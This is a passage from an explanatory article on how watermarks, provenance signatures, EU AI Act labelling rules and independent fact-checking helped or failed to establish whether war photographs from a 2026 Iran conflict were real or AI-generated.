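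Invisible watermarks that identify AI images survive better because they are part of the picture. One exposed the false satellite image of the base in Qatar. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* describes how another exposed a picture of an Iranian footballer holding up a pink school bag in memory of the Minab girls. But a picture without a watermark could be a photograph or could come from a generator that doesn't add one, so the absence of a watermark could not have proved that the photograph of the graves was real.

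A signature could have helped there by answering both the charge that AI made the picture and the claim that it dated from the pandemic. It would have done less to persuade people who thought Iran's government controlled the camera. Kouchari's record would have listed heavy editing, which his accusers could have used against him. A record can also endanger a witness where guards search phones at checkpoints, as Iranian guards did in January 2026. Apps such as Proofmode and Tella let witnesses decide which identifying details to attach.

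There is little evidence that provenance signatures make people believe true pictures. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) showed provenance information to 595 people in Britain and the United States. It often made them doubt deceptive images, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some also disbelieved truthful images. Incomplete provenance information will be common as long as most platforms strip or ignore it.

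### Labels required by law

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer generators must mark what they produce so that software can detect it, and professional users must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake. Obvious satire needs only a discreet notice, a rule that would cover the depiction of Jesus and Trump. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

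These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marks. It is too soon, in early December 2026, to know how many companies comply. The law came too late to affect the photographs and fakes of the war's first months, and it is hard to enforce against an anonymous account in another country using a free model.

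Labels could backfire in two ways. If people come to expect a label on every fake, they may trust fakes that have none. A label can also make people doubt something true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in Britain and the United States and found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A label could likewise make people doubt a real photograph that had only been brightened with AI.

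### People who check

Independent checking was most useful for the Minab photograph. Checkers could confirm it was authentic without trusting Iran's government, because the cemetery appeared on Google's maps and in more than one picture. But news agencies can also distribute altered images. According to DW, several agencies had to tell clients to remove pictures from a supplier called SalamPix after AI-altered images reached newsrooms. Checking also became harder during the war. The Decoder reports that a satellite company increased the delay before releasing its pictures from four days to two weeks.

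The evidence that corrections change beliefs is better than the evidence for signatures or labels. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effect remained more than two weeks later. Calling a real photograph AI-generated is also a false claim, so a good correction should help there too, though the experiments did not test war pictures.

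Unlike the participants, who were shown the corrections, Kouchari had to find an audience for his. Before posting the photographs, he wrote that even raw photographs and hundreds of other proofs would not convince people who wanted to blame AI.
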